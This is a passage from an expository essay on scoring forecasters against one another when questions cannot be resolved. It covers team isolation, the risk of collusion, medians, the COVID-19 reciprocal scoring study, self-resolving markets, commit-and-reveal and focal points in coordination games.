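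2. Hide who is on which team, including people's professions and known views as well as their names.
3. Have everyone answer alone before they have any contact with teammates.
4. If respondents may talk after that, let them talk only to their own team, on a message board that the organiser can read.
5. Show nobody another team's answers, or a running average of them, until every answer is final.
6. Score each answer against another team's median, or against one outsider whom the organiser draws after the answers are in. Use more than two teams if there are enough people.

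Respondents can imitate views they already know. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock worry that forecasters who decide the other team is full of China hawks obsessed with biological war might copy that supposed obsession instead of studying the question. The organiser has to persuade each team that the others are accurate without revealing the others' views. This is feasible with strangers who have good track records, but harder in a small field where everybody has read everybody else's papers.

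### What a friend on the other team is worth

Two friends on opposite teams of 50 agree to write 7, though neither has any reason to believe that answer. If the organiser scores each of them against one randomly drawn member of the other team, each has a 2% chance of being scored against the other. With a prize of 100, and if nobody else writes 7, the agreement is worth an expected 2 to each friend. Honest work is worth about 50 at the match rate and cost used earlier.

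The deal gets better as more people join it. Each accomplice on the other team adds 2 to the value of writing 7 and subtracts 1.4 from the value of honest work, because one fewer outsider is answering honestly. Writing 7 becomes the better choice once 15 of the 50 are accomplices, when it is worth 30 and honest work is worth 29. If there are four teams of 50 and the organiser draws from all three outside teams, the plotters need 45 accomplices.

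Random draws are much less effective against copying. If one friend does the work and passes on her real answer, the other can submit it without any effort and match honest outsiders 70% of the time, so copying is worth 70. The copied answer may well be right, but the organiser will count it as a second opinion when it only repeats the first. To prevent that, the organiser has to stop respondents from seeing or hearing each other's answers.

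When the cheats are a minority, scoring against the median gives better protection than scoring against a randomly drawn answer. Suppose an outside team has 51 members, and 41 answer honestly with figures between 5% and 15% while ten have agreed to write 90%. The median is the 26th answer in order of size, which is an honest one. A forecaster who joins the deal and writes 90% will miss the median, but she would match a random draw about 20% of the time. But if 26 of the 51 have joined the deal, the median is 90% and she matches it every time, compared with about half the time under a random draw.

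The median is also less sensitive to absurd answers than the average. When pay falls with the square of the distance from a randomly drawn outsider's answer, the best-paid answer is the average of the outsiders' likely answers. If 49 of them write 280,000 deaths and one writes 10 million, that average is about 474,000, but the median is still 280,000. Karger and colleagues scored against the median to keep a few outliers from affecting their results.

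Medians are less safe when honest opinion is split. If 25 people write 1% and 25 write 20%, the 51st person can set the median anywhere from 1% to 20%, and a friend who knows or can influence that person's answer could sell the information or influence.

### Two teams and thirteen policies

Karger and colleagues tried much of this procedure in the summer of 2020, in the COVID-19 study mentioned earlier. The 22 forecasters in the final sample estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020 and in 2021. They then estimated the 2020 figure again for each of eleven single policies and two bundles, assuming it took effect immediately nationwide. The difference between the two estimates gave the policy's estimated effect. For 2021, they did this for only five of the thirteen.

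For each question, forecasters gave five percentiles of their forecast for deaths, from the 5th to the 95th. Their pay depended on the squared distance between these numbers and the other team's medians. Everyone worked alone for the first four days of the two-week tournament. After that, they could use message boards and see their own team's median.

The teams ranked the policies similarly. The rank correlation between their median estimates of lives saved in 2020 was 0.83, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Agreement was weaker on the pessimistic and optimistic estimates, at 0.60 for the 25th percentile and 0.74 for the 75th. Together, the forecasters ranked a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order highest, with more than 40,000 lives saved, and a $20 billion vaccine prize lowest, with none saved in 2020.

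Some of this agreement comes from logic rather than knowledge of epidemics. If no policy does harm, a bundle should save at least as many lives as any policy in it, and a ban on gatherings of more than 10 people should save at least as many as a ban on gatherings of more than 50. If two teams ranked the thirteen policies at random but followed those rules, their rankings would still correlate at about 0.32 on average.

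The rest of the agreement could come from good judgement or from shared sources, since both teams could read the same epidemiological models, clinical papers and news stories. A mistake in those sources would not have lowered the correlation. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warn that agreement between teams does not guarantee truth, because the teams may share a misconception.

The forecasts of total deaths could eventually be compared with what happened. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the United States reported just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, but the country had reported just under 317,000 by the end of September. The median forecaster had given only a 5% chance that the 2021 total would exceed 300,000.

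Anyone who had foreseen 379,000 deaths would probably have lost money by saying so, because the other team's median is unlikely to have been near that number. The forecasters' misses don't prove bias, since in August 2020 they had to guess how the winter would go. They also don't prove that the ranking was wrong, because a forecaster can misjudge the size of an epidemic and still know that masks will help sooner than a vaccine prize.

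Later research gave the forecasts mixed support. Karger and colleagues cite a study of 114 European regions by Sharma and others, which found that restrictions on large gatherings were among the least effective measures, as the forecasters had expected. But the forecasters ranked the stay-at-home order above every other single policy, and several studies found only weak evidence that such orders work. Karger and colleagues point out that their hypothetical order was stricter than many real ones, so those studies are limited evidence against the ranking.

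Strong forecasters can also share an error outside epidemiology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters in the 2022 existential risk tournament gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that language models later achieved on three tests. Experts in the field gave those scores probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%.

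After the COVID-19 tournament, 19 of the forecasters filled in an anonymous survey. Twelve said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their true beliefs, by 15% on average. Four of the 19 thought the other team might be biased in a particular direction, and three thought they had information that the other team lacked.

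The most common reason came from the design: seven forecasters thought their own team's median was a good proxy for the other team's, even if it was objectively inaccurate. The organisers had hidden the other team's answers, but from the fifth day they showed forecasters their own team's median, which was a close substitute. A forecaster who copies that median contributes nothing of her own. The organiser can avoid this by hiding every running median, or at least by keeping the private answers from the first four days and analysing them separately.

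### Evidence the other team lacks

Three forecasters out of 19 is a small number, but their reason is the main drawback of isolation. The better the isolation works, the less each forecaster can assume that the other side knows what she knows.

Suppose a forecaster is paid more the closer her answer is to another team's median. On the public evidence, she would put the chance of some disaster at 10%, but she then finds an article that raises her estimate to 30%. If nobody on the other team sees the article, their median will stay at 10%, and she will earn the most by writing 10%. If they are sure to see it and agree with her, she should write 30%. If they might see it, and her pay falls with the square of the distance between her answer and their median, she should move from 10% towards 30% in proportion to the chance that they find it.

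The first row of the table uses the calculation by Karger and colleagues described earlier, in which each of 50 outsiders has an independent 10% chance of finding the article. The other rows keep each person's chance at 10% but change how those chances are connected.

| How outsiders might find the article | Chance that all 50 miss it | Her best-paid answer |
|---|---|---|
| Each searches independently | 0.5% | 29.9% |
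| Five groups of ten each rely on a different newsletter | 59% | 18.2% |
| There is a 20% chance of a translation, which each person would then have an even chance of seeing | 80% | 14% |
| All 50 rely on the same newspaper | 90% | 12% |

Adding people hardly helps in the last two cases, and even the 0.5% requires the person who finds the article to tell the team and convince at least half of it. If 50 people search independently and never speak, about five will find the article, and the median will barely change. Scoring against a median therefore keeps a few well-informed people from moving the target, just as it keeps a few cheats from profiting, which is why Karger and colleagues want information to flow freely inside each team.

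How she found the article also affects whether she uses it. If it turned up in an ordinary web search, others will probably find it the same way, and she can use it with some confidence. She is most likely to suppress evidence that reached her through an unusual language, a personal contact or a rare speciality, even though an organiser may have recruited her for exactly those things.

In *Mantic Monday 11/15*, Alexander suggests that the method, taken to the limit, just amounts to banning insider trading, which is supposed to be good. This comparison seems too favourable. Insider trading bans protect other traders, but a forecasting organiser has no traders to protect and wants to hear from someone in a laboratory who knows that a dangerous experiment is under way.

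Asking each question in two forms recovers some of what is lost by isolating respondents. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose *shadowing*, which pairs long-range questions about the world with questions about what the other team will predict. They intend it to give forecasters quick feedback, but it also lets a forecaster who believes 30% and expects the other team to say 10% report both numbers and still be paid for the second. If her two answers differ widely, the organiser has reason to ask her what she knows. When a question will never resolve, she earns nothing for the first answer, so whether she gives it honestly depends on her conscience and her reputation.

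### When people see one another's answers

Conversation doesn't always make groups worse, which makes isolation harder to justify. Some well-known evidence that it can comes from *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011), which reports an experiment with 144 people. According to Scientific American, the volunteers estimated facts such as the population density of Switzerland, five times each. Some saw other people's estimates between guesses and others did not.

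Lorenz and colleagues reported three effects of seeing other people's estimates. People's answers became more alike without becoming more accurate as a group. The truth also tended to end up near the edge of the range of answers. For example, if the truth is 100 and people guessing alone answer anything from 80 to 500, the range contains the truth. If they see one another's guesses and converge on answers between 200 and 300, the range excludes it, and an organiser reading the answers would think the question nearly settled. Finally, people became more confident once their estimates had converged, although they were no more accurate.

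These volunteers earned money for correct estimates and had nothing to gain by agreeing. Peer scoring would also have given them a financial reason to converge, as it did for the players in *Trick or Treat*.

Other experiments found that contact helps. *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) challenged the idea that people must answer independently for a crowd to be accurate. Participants in online networks of 40 estimated quantities such as the calories in food. Everyone first answered privately. Most then saw information about their connections' answers and could revise their own, while a control group revised in isolation.

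Group estimates improved in decentralised networks, where no member had more influence than the rest, but got worse in centralised networks, where one person's answer reached far more people than anybody else's. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation the key network property for the wisdom of crowds.

Seeing one another's guesses can make a group's average more accurate, and one way this can happen is that better-informed people change their minds less. Suppose the true value is 100 and three people guess 100, 160 and 190, for an average of 150. If each moves halfway towards the average of the other two, the group average is still 150. But if the first person is sure of her answer and stays at 100 while the others move, the average falls to 137.5. *Accuracy-Risk Trade-Off Due to Social Learning in Crowd-Sourced Financial Predictions* cites earlier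 work in which picking out the people who resisted social influence made collective predictions more accurate.

An organiser who pays for agreement pays that first person to move. If that person expects the others to end up around 155, she does better by moving from 100 to join them, and the group loses the improvement her stubbornness would have brought. The favourable results from decentralised networks therefore don't transfer directly to peer scoring, even if the organiser copies the network exactly.

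Later work suggests that the networks are only part of the explanation. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people in all and found that the effect of centralisation depended on how the first estimates were distributed. To see why it might, suppose nine people guess 100 and one guesses 1,100, so the average is 200. If one of the nine is at the centre of the network and everyone moves halfway towards her guess, the average falls to 150. The new average is more accurate if the truth is 100 and less accurate if it is 200, and an organiser asking an unanswerable question cannot tell which is the case.

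Exchanging information can also make individuals more accurate while making the group's average less accurate. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024) pooled earlier experiments and found that people were more likely to improve or stay the same than to get worse after exchanging information, even in groups whose collective estimate got worse. This can happen because errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. If the truth is 100 and two people guess 40 and 160, their average is exactly right. If they talk and then say 90 and 130, each is closer to the truth but their average is now 110, which is a worse result for an organiser who only wants the average.

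If respondents see one another's answers, most of the benefit may come from the first exchange, with later exchanges mostly giving them more practice at predicting one another. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, groups of six estimated proportions over three rounds. On a scale of 0 to 100, the median individual error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after the first exchange, but only to 9.8 after the second.

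Exchanging reasons may improve estimates more than exchanging numbers. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) had language models estimate the number of plastic disks in a jar from 14 photographs. Models that saw one another's numbers improved somewhat, but models that discussed the question improved more. The average of 12 consensus estimates was much more accurate than the average of 36 individual ones. The paper reports that studies with people, including work by Navajas and colleagues, found similar results.

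Those consensus estimates came from separate discussions, so the design still kept respondents largely apart. A single discussion among everybody would have produced only one estimate, with nothing to average. *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (2026) uses the term *consensus on error* for a group's convergence on a wrong value. Separate groups at least give the organiser a chance to notice when this has happened in one of them.

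### Answering alone, talking and answering again

Several established methods for consulting experts combine private answers with an exchange of views. In the *Delphi* method, experts answer a questionnaire privately, a facilitator sends back an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts revise their answers privately. The cycle can repeat. Anonymity keeps a famous expert from having outsized influence on the others.

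The *IDEA* protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") allows more direct contact. Experts research the question and each give a private estimate. They then see the group's anonymised estimates, discuss the reasons for the differences, and give a second private estimate. The organiser combines the second estimates, so the experts don't have to agree on a figure.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend Delphi-style debate inside reciprocal scoring teams, where every member gives an independent judgement and reasons before the discussion starts. If the teams' forecasts then diverge, the organiser can run another round in which each team predicts how the other reacted to the first set of forecasts and explanations.

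The 2022 existential risk tournament shows that long discussion does not always lead to agreement. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months in a four-stage process that rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accuracy. The two groups' estimates of the risk of human extinction were still far apart at the end. However, Alexander notes in *The Extinction Tournament* that the organisers mostly relied on people to give their honest impressions. Forecasters whose income depended mainly on matching one another might have agreed sooner.

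An organiser who adds peer scoring to one of these methods has to choose which answers to pay for. If only the final answers earn money, a respondent can write anything in the first round and then take a number from the discussion. Paying for the first answers as well gives everyone a reason to do some work alone before the discussion.

How a prize is awarded also affects what teammates discuss. In a contest that pays only the best forecaster on each team, forecasters have a reason to keep useful articles from their teammates. In the COVID-19 tournament, each forecaster's bonus depended on how far her own forecast was from the other team's median, so helping a teammate did not reduce her bonus.

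Discussion within a team leaves the other team uninformed, so the forecaster with the unusual article still has a reason to leave it out of her forecast. The organiser can deal with this by sharing evidence between the teams while keeping their answers separate. Each team submits its articles and arguments, the organiser removes names and forecasts, and every team receives the combined file before giving final answers. The forecaster can then expect the other team to have read her article, and can move her forecast towards 30% without expecting to lose money.

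The drawback is that all the teams now work from the same file. If the article is wrong, it can mislead every team at once, and their later agreement will be weaker evidence than if they had found it separately. The private answers from before the file went out are worth keeping because they show whether the teams agreed only after reading it. If so, the organiser knows which documents to check.

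## Setting when answers are given and when the round ends

Keeping teams apart does little good if one answers on Monday and the other on Friday, because the second team has four days to learn the first team's answers. The organiser can collect sealed answers from everyone at once, give each respondent a random time to answer, or let respondents answer publicly one after another until the round ends at a random point.

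| Arrangement | What a respondent learns from others | What a would-be colluder cannot know | What leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous sealed answers | Nothing until all answers are final | Whether her partner kept the deal | Agreements made beforehand, and messages sent while answering is open |
| Random answering times, with answers sealed | Nothing officially | When her partner will answer, and alongside whom | The question and early answers, which respondents can pass to people still waiting |
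| Public sequence with a random stop | Every earlier answer | Whose answer will be the last | Every earlier answer, by design |

### Locking answers before anyone sees them

To keep answers sealed, the organiser usually needs only an online form that hides all answers until the deadline and accepts no changes after it. If respondents worry that the organiser might alter answers or show them to a favourite, they can use *commit-and-reveal*, which locks the answers without anyone having to hold them.

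1. Each respondent writes a short text containing her answer, her name and a long random string of characters.
2. She puts the text through a hash function, a public formula that turns any text into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, but nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the text.
3. She publishes the code before the deadline.
4. After the deadline everyone publishes the original texts, and anybody can check that they produce the codes.

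Without the random string, a rival could compute the codes for all 101 whole percentages and see which one matched. Including the name stops a respondent from copying someone else's code and then submitting the same text once that person reveals it.

A respondent can still refuse to reveal her answer. If she sees from the other answers that hers will lose money, she may claim to have lost her random string. The organiser can discourage this by taking a deposit from each respondent and keeping it if she doesn't reveal. Some online voting systems that pay strangers for agreeing on facts do this.

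Sealing answers stops respondents from copying them out of the organiser's records, but it does little to stop two friends from agreeing to write 7. Neither can see whether the other has kept the agreement, but neither has a reason to break it if each expects to be scored against the other. They can also talk while answering is open. Commit-and-reveal helps them a little, because a respondent can prove what she has committed to by showing a friend her text and random string.

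### Giving respondents random times

When respondents cannot all answer at once, for example because they are customers who buy a product at different times over several months, the organiser can score each person only against the few others who answer at about the same time. If 100 respondents answer in random groups of five, two friends have about a 4% chance of landing in the same group. Scoring within groups also keeps news from distorting the comparison, since two honest forecasters may disagree just because one answered before an announcement and the other after.

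The weakness of random times is that the first friend to answer can tell the second the question and her honest answer, and the second may have weeks to use them. Random times therefore work best when answering takes so little effort that copying saves little.

Staggered answers also let the organiser adjust the payments as answers arrive. *Partial Truthfulness in Minimal Peer Prediction Mechanisms with Limited Knowledge* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2018) starts from a rule that pays more for matching on an answer the organiser expects to be rare. The payment for a match is inversely proportional to the answer's expected share. In the chemical example, honesty is an equilibrium if the organiser sets the expected share of "yes" between 33.9% and 44.7%. Below that range, "yes" pays so well that even people with a "no" test prefer it, and above it everyone prefers "no".

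The organiser does not know this range but can find it by trying different figures on successive groups. Two honest respondents disagree about 42% of the time, whereas respondents who all say "yes" never disagree, so the organiser favours whichever figure produces the most disagreement. Radanovic and Faltings proved that the expected number of dishonest reports then grows only with the logarithm of the number of respondents. Going from a thousand respondents to a million would roughly double the expected number.

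The method doesn't require respondents to see one another's answers, but it does assume that they will be honest when honesty is an equilibrium. If they tossed coins instead of doing the test, they would disagree half the time, and the organiser would take the disagreement as a sign of honesty.

### A market that settles itself

Sealed answers prevent respondents from building on one another's evidence. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) instead propose showing every forecast to everyone who comes later.

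1. The organiser posts a starting probability for a yes-or-no question.
2. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, combines them with her own evidence and posts one forecast.
3. After every forecast, the organiser makes a random draw that ends the market with probability α.
4. When the market ends, the last k forecasters, including the very last, receive a flat fee. The organiser pays everyone else according to how much closer she brought the forecast to the final one.

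If the previous forecast was p, hers is q and the final one is r, her payment is

r × ln(q ÷ p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose she moves the forecast from 30% to 50% and the market ends at 60%. She earns 0.6 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.3) + 0.4 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.7), which is about 0.17. She would have earned the most, 0.19, by moving it to 60%, and would have lost 0.12 by moving it to 90%. If she had repeated the 30%, both logarithms would have been zero and so would her payment.

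With α at 5%, the market runs for 20 forecasts on average. With k at 5, any forecaster who posts has a 22.6% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of being among the last five and getting the flat fee. The market has the same chance of ending within five forecasts, in which case the organiser scores nobody. The organiser could avoid such short rounds by collecting, say, ten forecasts before the first draw.

The same market can run on contracts, which may be more familiar to traders. In an ordinary prediction market, a "yes" contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Here it would pay 60 cents if the final forecast was 60%.

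### Why the last forecast can stand in for the truth

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 40% chance of happening. Later evidence may move the market to 10% or 80%, and she can't tell which. But if she expected the market to end above 40% on average, she would already have a reason to raise her estimate. So if she reports honestly and later forecasters use her report properly, her best prediction of the final forecast is her own belief.

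But a forecaster can also influence the final forecast. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, the market stands at 50%, and the first forecaster's evidence could lead her to believe either 49% or 99%, but it leads her to 49%. The second and last forecaster knows almost nothing and will believe whatever the first one reports. If the first forecaster reports 49%, she earns almost nothing, but if she reports 99%, the second forecaster follows her and she earns about 0.64.

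This is why the last k forecasters get a flat fee. It guarantees that whoever sets the final forecast has at least k pieces of evidence that the forecaster being scored did not have. If k is large enough, the later evidence outweighs a lie, and the forecaster being scored gains nothing by lying.

How large k must be depends on how finely graded the evidence is. For the 70% accurate chemical test, Srinivasan and colleagues' formula guarantees honesty if k is at least 6. But suppose each result can also be strong or weak. A harmful chemical gives a strong "yes" 36% of the time, a weak "yes" 34%, a weak "no" 16% and a strong "no" 14%, and a harmless one gives the same figures in reverse. The formula then requires a k of 89, because it has to rule out even the small lie of reporting a weak "yes" as a strong one. These are worst-case guarantees, and fewer forecasters might be enough. Still, with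 α at 5% and k at 89, about 99% of forecasters would get the flat fee, so the organiser would need a much lower α and well over a hundred forecasters.

The proof also assumes that forecasters start from a common prior and know that they share it, update perfectly on new evidence, and don't mind risk. Each piece of evidence must be informative, but not too informative. The assumption least likely to hold is that the forecasters' pieces of evidence are independent of one another once the truth is given. This holds for chemical tests that go wrong for separate reasons, but not for twenty forecasters who have read the same newspaper. The last forecaster knows little more than the first, and if the newspaper is wrong, the market pays people for moving towards the newspaper's mistake.

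The proof also doesn't account for the cost of gathering evidence, as Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the organiser pays $1,000 times the score in the chemical example, starting from the 20% base rate. The first forecaster to run a test and report honestly earns $53 on average. By the sixteenth, the earlier tests have mostly settled the question, and another test earns only $10 on average. If a test costs $20, the sixteenth forecaster is better off copying the fifteenth. If everyone after her does the same, the final forecast contains no new evidence, which removes the check that made misleading reports unprofitable for early forecasters.

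Forecasters could be split into two separate markets and scored against the other market's final forecast. They then can't mislead the person they are scored against, but they have a reason to hedge towards the common prior, because that person hasn't seen their evidence. Each market also gathers only half the evidence, which is why Srinivasan and colleagues prefer a single market.

### What random stopping does about collusion

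In the proof, random stopping gives the last few forecasters a reason to be honest. If everyone knew that the twentieth forecast would be the last, forecasters 16 to 20 would know they would get the flat fee whatever they wrote, and the organiser would score the first fifteen against a number that nobody had a reason to get right. With a random stop, everyone who posts has a 77.4% chance of being scored. Srinivasan and colleagues note that the organiser could instead end the market with k people it trusts.

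They do not claim that random stopping prevents collusion, and they prove that the market also has an uninformative equilibrium in which everyone posts the same number. They consider this equilibrium unattractive because everyone the organiser scores earns nothing in it, except possibly the first forecaster.

That exception matters if forecasters can share their winnings. Suppose the market starts at 30% and everyone agrees to post 99%. The first forecaster, if scored, earns 1.14 and the others earn nothing. Honest forecasters who moved the market from 30% to 60% would earn at most 0.19 between them, since each one's gain starts where the previous one's ended. So a group that includes everybody and splits the money can earn six times as much by lying. It doesn't matter when the market stops, because whoever is last will post 99%.

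Random stopping makes smaller deals harder. If the organiser announced that the market would end after 20 forecasts, the person in twentieth place could tell a friend in advance what she was going to post. Under random stopping with α at 5%, the market has only a 5% chance of ending with her forecast, even if it reaches her.

Srinivasan and colleagues come closest to using randomness against coordination. They discuss a faster version of the market that scores each forecaster against the person a fixed number of places later. If that number is even, forecasters can alternate between 1% and 99%. Each forecaster matches the forecast used to score her and moves as far as possible from the previous one, so she earns 4.5. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest hiding the number of places, choosing the scoring forecast at random, or scoring everyone against the same final forecast. If that final forecast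 were 99%, everyone who posted 1% would lose 4.5.

### Ending when trading goes quiet

If a round ends without warning, participants have no time to answer a misleading final forecast. In *Collective Intelligence in Science*, Osipov and Osipov (2026) propose a market that cannot close until a period of announced length has passed without a trade, so other traders always have time to respond. Everyone starts with the same limited amount of play money, which the organiser can later convert into real rewards, and they can post evidence in a public chat. After the market closes, a random draw decides which side wins, using the final price as the probability of "yes".

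The design rewards the forecaster with the unusual article for publishing it. Suppose the price is 30% and the article would persuade everyone that the true chance is 60%. She buys "yes" contracts at 0.30 each and then posts the article. The price rises to 60%, so each contract has a 60% chance of paying 1 and she gains 0.30 per contract on average. If she keeps the article to herself, Osipov and Osipov expect the other traders to push the price back to 30%, which would leave her with no gain.

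This requires that other traders can check the evidence, which they can do with an article but not with a specialist's hunch. They must also trade on the question itself, because if they all buy "yes" and drive the price to 99%, the draw will almost certainly pay them, whatever the truth is. Osipov and Osipov accept that one party might control every trader, but think it unlikely in a large group and point out that an automated trading system can cap the organiser's loss. Their argument is theoretical, and their case against manipulation is informal.

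### Tests of self-resolving markets

Experiments are needed to show whether real traders answer the question or play a beauty contest. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, expected them to answer it. They describe a market that settles at its own price at a time the traders don't know. Each trader has to guess what the others will trade on, and Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams argue that only the content of the question is sure to stand out to all of them. They call this the "face value" hypothesis. They also point to the stock market, where investors never learn a share's correct value but still tend to trade on a company's prospects.

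However, traders can see more than the question, including the current price and any nearby round number. They could use these to coordinate, since Schelling's respondents did so with far less information.

Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams ran otherwise identical markets, settling half on real outcomes and half on the markets' own prices. Trading was very similar in the two kinds of market. But the study had only six traders, four students in Canterbury and two professionals in Melbourne, and Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams say it was too small for statistical conclusions.

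A later study, also titled *Self-resolving information markets* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2020), supports them more strongly. It found that trading was significantly more alike in matching markets of the two kinds than in randomly paired markets, and that the two kinds had "practically equivalent" average accuracy. This is the most direct evidence that a market can settle at its own price and remain accurate. But the study needed questions with known outcomes to measure accuracy, and traders may be more inclined to take such questions at face value than questions nobody has much idea how to answer.

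In a proper test of self-resolution, traders must also know from the start that no outcome will decide their pay. Suppose traders bet on whether scientific studies will replicate, and the organiser settles some contracts at their final prices because nobody completed the replications. Good prices would be weak evidence for self-resolution, because the traders would have expected real results.

None of these experiments tested the payment formula or the random draw that Srinivasan and colleagues propose, and Srinivasan and colleagues call testing their design the most important next step. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a 2025 review of more than 25 ways of paying for unverifiable answers, concluded that these methods cannot yet be recommended for use in science, policy or business. It found the evidence sparse and weak, mainly because most of the payment rules are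 too complicated to explain to respondents. An organiser who tries a self-resolving market would do better to show forecasters worked examples, such as the move from 30% to 50%, than the formula.

### Asking before and after the evidence arrives

Timing can also remove the need for respondents to share a prior, which some payment rules require. In *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, Witkowski and Parkes let each respondent start from her own beliefs and ask her for one prediction before she receives her signal and another afterwards.

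In their example, a woman orders a camera online, and the shop asks her how likely another buyer is to be happy with it. She answers 59%. When the camera arrives, she finds the pictures disappointing and lowers her answer to 34%. The shop infers from the drop that she didn't like the camera, without ever asking her. It then scores both of her predictions against another buyer's experience, which it infers in the same way. She earns 1.54 if the other buyer was also disappointed and 1.40 if the other buyer was happy.

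The method also works for the chemical example. Before her own test, a respondent expects a peer to get "yes" 38% of the time. After her test gives a "yes", she expects this 44.7% of the time. She still thinks "no" is more likely, but her estimate has gone up, so the organiser records a "yes".

The organiser must get the first prediction before the participant receives the signal. If the buyer gave both numbers after trying the camera, her best strategy would be to say 34% twice, and the shop could not tell whether the camera had raised or lowered her opinion. Travel sites can enforce the order by asking at booking and again after the stay, and journals by asking reviewers for an opinion on the abstract before sending the full paper. The order is much harder to enforce with a specialist in pandemics, who has gathered most of her evidence over twenty years. An organiser can ask her for a forecast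 before and after she reads a new file, but the change will show only how the file affected her forecast.

The method works only for signals with two possible values, and it does not stop collusion. In the chemical example, honest respondents earn about 1.53 on average. If all respondents instead agree to say 99% first and 100% afterwards, the organiser records a "yes" from everyone and pays each almost 2.

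## Putting the question in different forms

Even when respondents are isolated and their answers are sealed, they can converge on cues such as a round number, a familiar name or the option at the top of the list. The organiser can weaken some of these cues by giving respondents different *frames*. A frame is the question's wording, units, order and labels.

### How people settle on the same answer

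Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, compared the answers people choose for themselves with those they give when trying to match someone else, which Schelling's informal problems had not done. They let some people answer requests such as "write down any year" however they wished. They randomly paired others with an unidentified person in the same room and asked them to try to match that person's answer. *Common salience* (Geurts, 2015) lists the most common answers.

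| Request | Answering freely | Trying to match |
|---|---|---|
| Any flower | Rose 35%, daffodil 14%, daisy 10% | Rose 67%, daisy 13%, daffodil 7% |
| Any colour | Blue 39%, red 33%, green 13% | Red 59%, blue 28% |
| Any year | 1971 8%, 1990 7%, 2000 7% | 1990 61%, 2000 11%, 1969 6% |

On these figures, two people who named a year freely would match at most 6% of the time, and two people trying to match would succeed at least 38% of the time. Blue was the most popular colour among people who answered freely, but people who wanted to match mostly wrote red. An organiser therefore can't find a question's focal points just by asking people which answer comes to mind.

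Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) found in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* that labels lose much of their power when people have another reason to choose. In one of their games, people imagined that they and a University of Chicago student each had to choose one of two Chicago skyscrapers, and would earn money if they chose the same one. When both buildings paid the same, 90% of 60 people chose the famous Sears Tower, so a random pair would match about 82% of the time. When one building paid one player a dollar more and the other building paid the other player a dollar more, only 60% of 99 people chose the Sears Tower, and a random pair would match about 52% of the time, hardly better than chance.

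Forecasters who slightly prefer to give their own honest answers may be just as hard to coordinate on a round number. This is a guess, because the skyscraper players had no honest answer to prefer and were playing for imaginary money.

### A cue works only if others notice it

Bacharach and Bernasconi (1997), in *The Variable Frame Theory of Focal Points*, use "frame" to mean the set of attributes a player thinks about. In their theory, players choose rationally, but only among the options they can pick out using those attributes. The organiser controls what is on the page but can only influence what respondents notice.

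Bacharach and Stahl (1997), in *Variable-Frame Level-N Theory*, illustrate the theory with a row of wine bottles, identical except that one has a different shape. Two players win if they choose the same bottle. If there are ten bottles, a player who doesn't notice the shapes can only pick at random, and matches 10% of the time. A player who does notice can also choose the odd bottle. If v is the chance that her partner notices it too and chooses it, she matches with probability

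v + (1 − v)/10

because a partner who doesn't notice picks at random. This is 55% if v is one half and 19% if v is one tenth. Since it is above 10% whenever v is above zero, an organiser who makes a cue harder to notice reduces what it earns but doesn't remove the reason to use it.

Sometimes no attribute picks out a single object. Two bottles might have a small scratch, and four others a red label. Players who both choose a scratched bottle at random match half the time, and players who both choose a red-labelled one match a quarter of the time. A scratched bottle is the better choice only if the partner is more than 50% likely to have noticed the scratches. An experiment by Bacharach and Bernasconi confirmed that players make this trade-off, along with most of the theory's other claims about such games. Forecasters who want to avoid work face a similar choice. They could try to match on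 a specific figure from a little-known report, which few people know, or on a round percentage, which everybody knows about but which could be any of several.

A player also cannot allow for something she hasn't thought of. If she suspected that her partner was looking at the shapes, she would be thinking about shapes herself. Charness and Sontuoso (2023), in *The Doors of Perception*, tested what happens when players think about more attributes. Each player saw the same three coloured shapes as her partner, in the same column, and earned $1.25 if the two chose the same one. Before choosing, some players had to estimate how likely others were to have noticed the colours, the shapes and the order. Their partners did not get these questions, and the players knew that.

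The extra questions made players match less often. Players tended to choose the object that stood out on the attribute they thought their partner had noticed, but they disagreed widely about which attribute that was. This suggests telling forecasters that others may see different units, wording or order, without saying who sees what. A forecaster who doesn't know this has no reason to distrust a round number, even if choosing it will lose her money.

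### Shuffling, blank boxes, units, reversal and paraphrase

If respondents choose from a list, the organiser can shuffle the options separately for each of them. With four options in a fixed order, two respondents who always choose the first will match every time. After shuffling, they match only 25% of the time, no better than if they chose at random. The organiser must add any letter labels after shuffling, because if the letters move with the options, everyone can still match by choosing "A".

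Respondents also have to believe that the order varies. In *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points* (Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2024), each player received the options on face-down cards and shuffled them for fifteen seconds before looking. A player who shuffles her own cards can see that position is useless as a cue. An online organiser would have to explain the shuffling to respondents instead.

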